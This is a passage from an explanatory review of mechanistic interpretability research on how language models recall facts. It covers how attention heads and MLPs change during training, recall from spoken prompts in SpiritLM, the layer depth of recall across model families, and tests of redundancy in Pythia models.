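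The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Of the heads that were general in one copy of the model, 95% were still general in the next. Of the heads specialised in particular answers, only 48% kept that role and 29% became inactive. The model's accuracy was high for much of this period. It reached 80% after about 104 billion training tokens on facts whose answers were mostly places, and after about 293 billion on names of authors, directors and chief executives. A model can apparently keep giving right answers while the heads that help to produce them change.

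The specialised heads in the last intermediate copy of the model had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the final model, where 1 would mean identical sets. The two copies are about 1.9 trillion tokens apart, so the low overlap does not necessarily mean that the heads changed rapidly late in training.

MLPs looked much more stable than attention heads. All 32 were active throughout, and most kept a general role. This fits the idea that MLPs provide a steady store while attention changes how the model reads from it, but MLPs and heads are hard to compare fairly. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, and some could change roles without changing the role of the whole MLP. Hakimi and colleagues also used a stricter threshold for MLPs, and they say this may have made the MLPs look more general. Their method measures contributions without disabling anything, so it doesn't establish which heads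 the model needed.

Training after this first stage may change less. The DeepSeek versions of Qwen and Llama models mostly produced the same patterns as the models they came from.

### Spoken prompts

A model might also recall a fact differently when the prompt is spoken. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 trained further on speech. It converts audio into sound tokens, which go through the same layers as written text. The researchers used synthetic speech to compare causal traces for the written and spoken versions of 754 factual prompts.

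With written prompts, SpiritLM's traces were nearly identical to the original Llama 2's, with strong effects in MLPs at the subject. Learning to process speech had not noticeably changed how the model recalled facts from text. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, though some remained around the subject in both the MLPs and attention.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores a separate set of facts for speech. A spoken name usually takes many more tokens than a written one, so restoring the state at one token recovers less of the name. The researchers also had to estimate which sound tokens belonged to the subject before adding noise. The speech was also imperfect, since an automatic transcription got 19% of the words wrong, perhaps largely because of proper names.

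Modica and colleagues can't tell whether such problems caused the weaker traces or whether the model represents speech too differently from text to fully use the same mechanism. They also tested only one speech model.

### Location in larger models

The layer where recall takes place has no fixed number across models, so it is more useful to express it as a share of the network's depth:

| Model | Parameters | What the figure measures | Layer | Share of depth |
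|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | Peak after restoring one hidden state | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| GPT-J | 6B | MLPs selected for editing | 3–8 of 28 | 11–29% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | MLPs selected for editing | 6–10 of 44 | 14–23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | End of the shortest path found | 4.6 of 32 | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | End of the shortest path found | 8.0 of 36 | 22% |

The first row comes from Meng and colleagues, the next two from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, and the last two from Hochman and colleagues.

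Recall seems to happen at a shallower relative depth in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in the smaller GPT-2 XL. But GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J, and the middle of its range is at almost the same relative depth (18% and 20%). The measures also differ, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX run attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer instead of one after the other. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are about the same size and were given the same test, yet their results differ by eight percentage points.

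The fraction of a model's layers used to process a subject can also change with model size even if recall works the same way. If every model needed seven layers to process a subject, it would finish 58% of the way through GPT-2 small's 12 layers and 15% of the way through GPT-2 XL's 48.

Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems. Meng and colleagues traced GPT-2 medium, large and XL, and found a strong effect of MLPs at the last subject token in each. The peak layers differed, but the paper gives them only in plots. Choe and colleagues found the same role for early MLPs in all four GPT-2 models, though in GPT-2 large early attention mattered as well. In the Llama family, removing early attention did the most damage in the 3-billion-parameter model, while MLPs mattered most in the 1-billion and 8-billion models. Both exceptions fall in the middle of their family's size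 range, which would be odd if size determined where recall happens.

The best candidate for an effect of model size is in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh found that the most important head for factual recall was in layer 4 of the 0.5-billion-parameter model but in layer 0 of the two larger ones, and calls this a phase transition. Three models is a small sample for that claim, and for the smallest model the paper gives the number of removals needed as eight in the text but one in a table. Layer 0 also mattered for a task that doesn't involve stored facts, so the change may concern how these models process text in general.

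### Redundancy in larger models

If larger models stored facts more redundantly, researchers should have to disable more of the network before recall fails. Venkatesh's results for Pythia come closest to testing this. The table shows how many attention heads had to be disabled before accuracy fell by 80%, first on the facts that each model could recall and then on 84 facts that all three could recall.

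| Model | Total heads | Removed, own facts | Removed, shared facts | Share of heads, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 135 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 36 | 50 | 13% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 93 | 9% |

When each model was tested on its own facts, the larger models were much easier to disrupt. On the shared facts, the number of heads first fell and then rose as the models got larger, while the share of heads fell throughout. The experiment can therefore support opposite conclusions about the effect of size. The figure for Pythia-160M is also hard to explain, because information about the subject can reach the last token only through attention, and this model had lost nearly all of its attention.

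The result for Pythia-6.9B depended heavily on which facts were tested. The shared facts are mostly easy, since even the smallest model could recall them. The largest model also favoured the right answers more strongly on these facts than on its own list. An answer with a large lead can stay on top after more damage to the model, even if the model stores the fact only once. Larger models also recall more obscure facts, so testing each model on everything it can recall compares easy facts in small models with a mixture of easy and hard facts in large ones.

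None of these studies shows that larger models store facts in a different place or more redundantly. Hochman and colleagues have the most direct evidence of alternative paths, but their two models are about the same size and come from different families. In most of the other comparisons, the models differ in architecture or training text as well as size.

The Pythia family would allow a better test, because its models learned from the same text and share a basic design. Researchers could search for first and second paths in every size, using the same facts and matching them for how strongly each model prefers the right answer. Depth would still vary along with width, so separating their effects would require new models.
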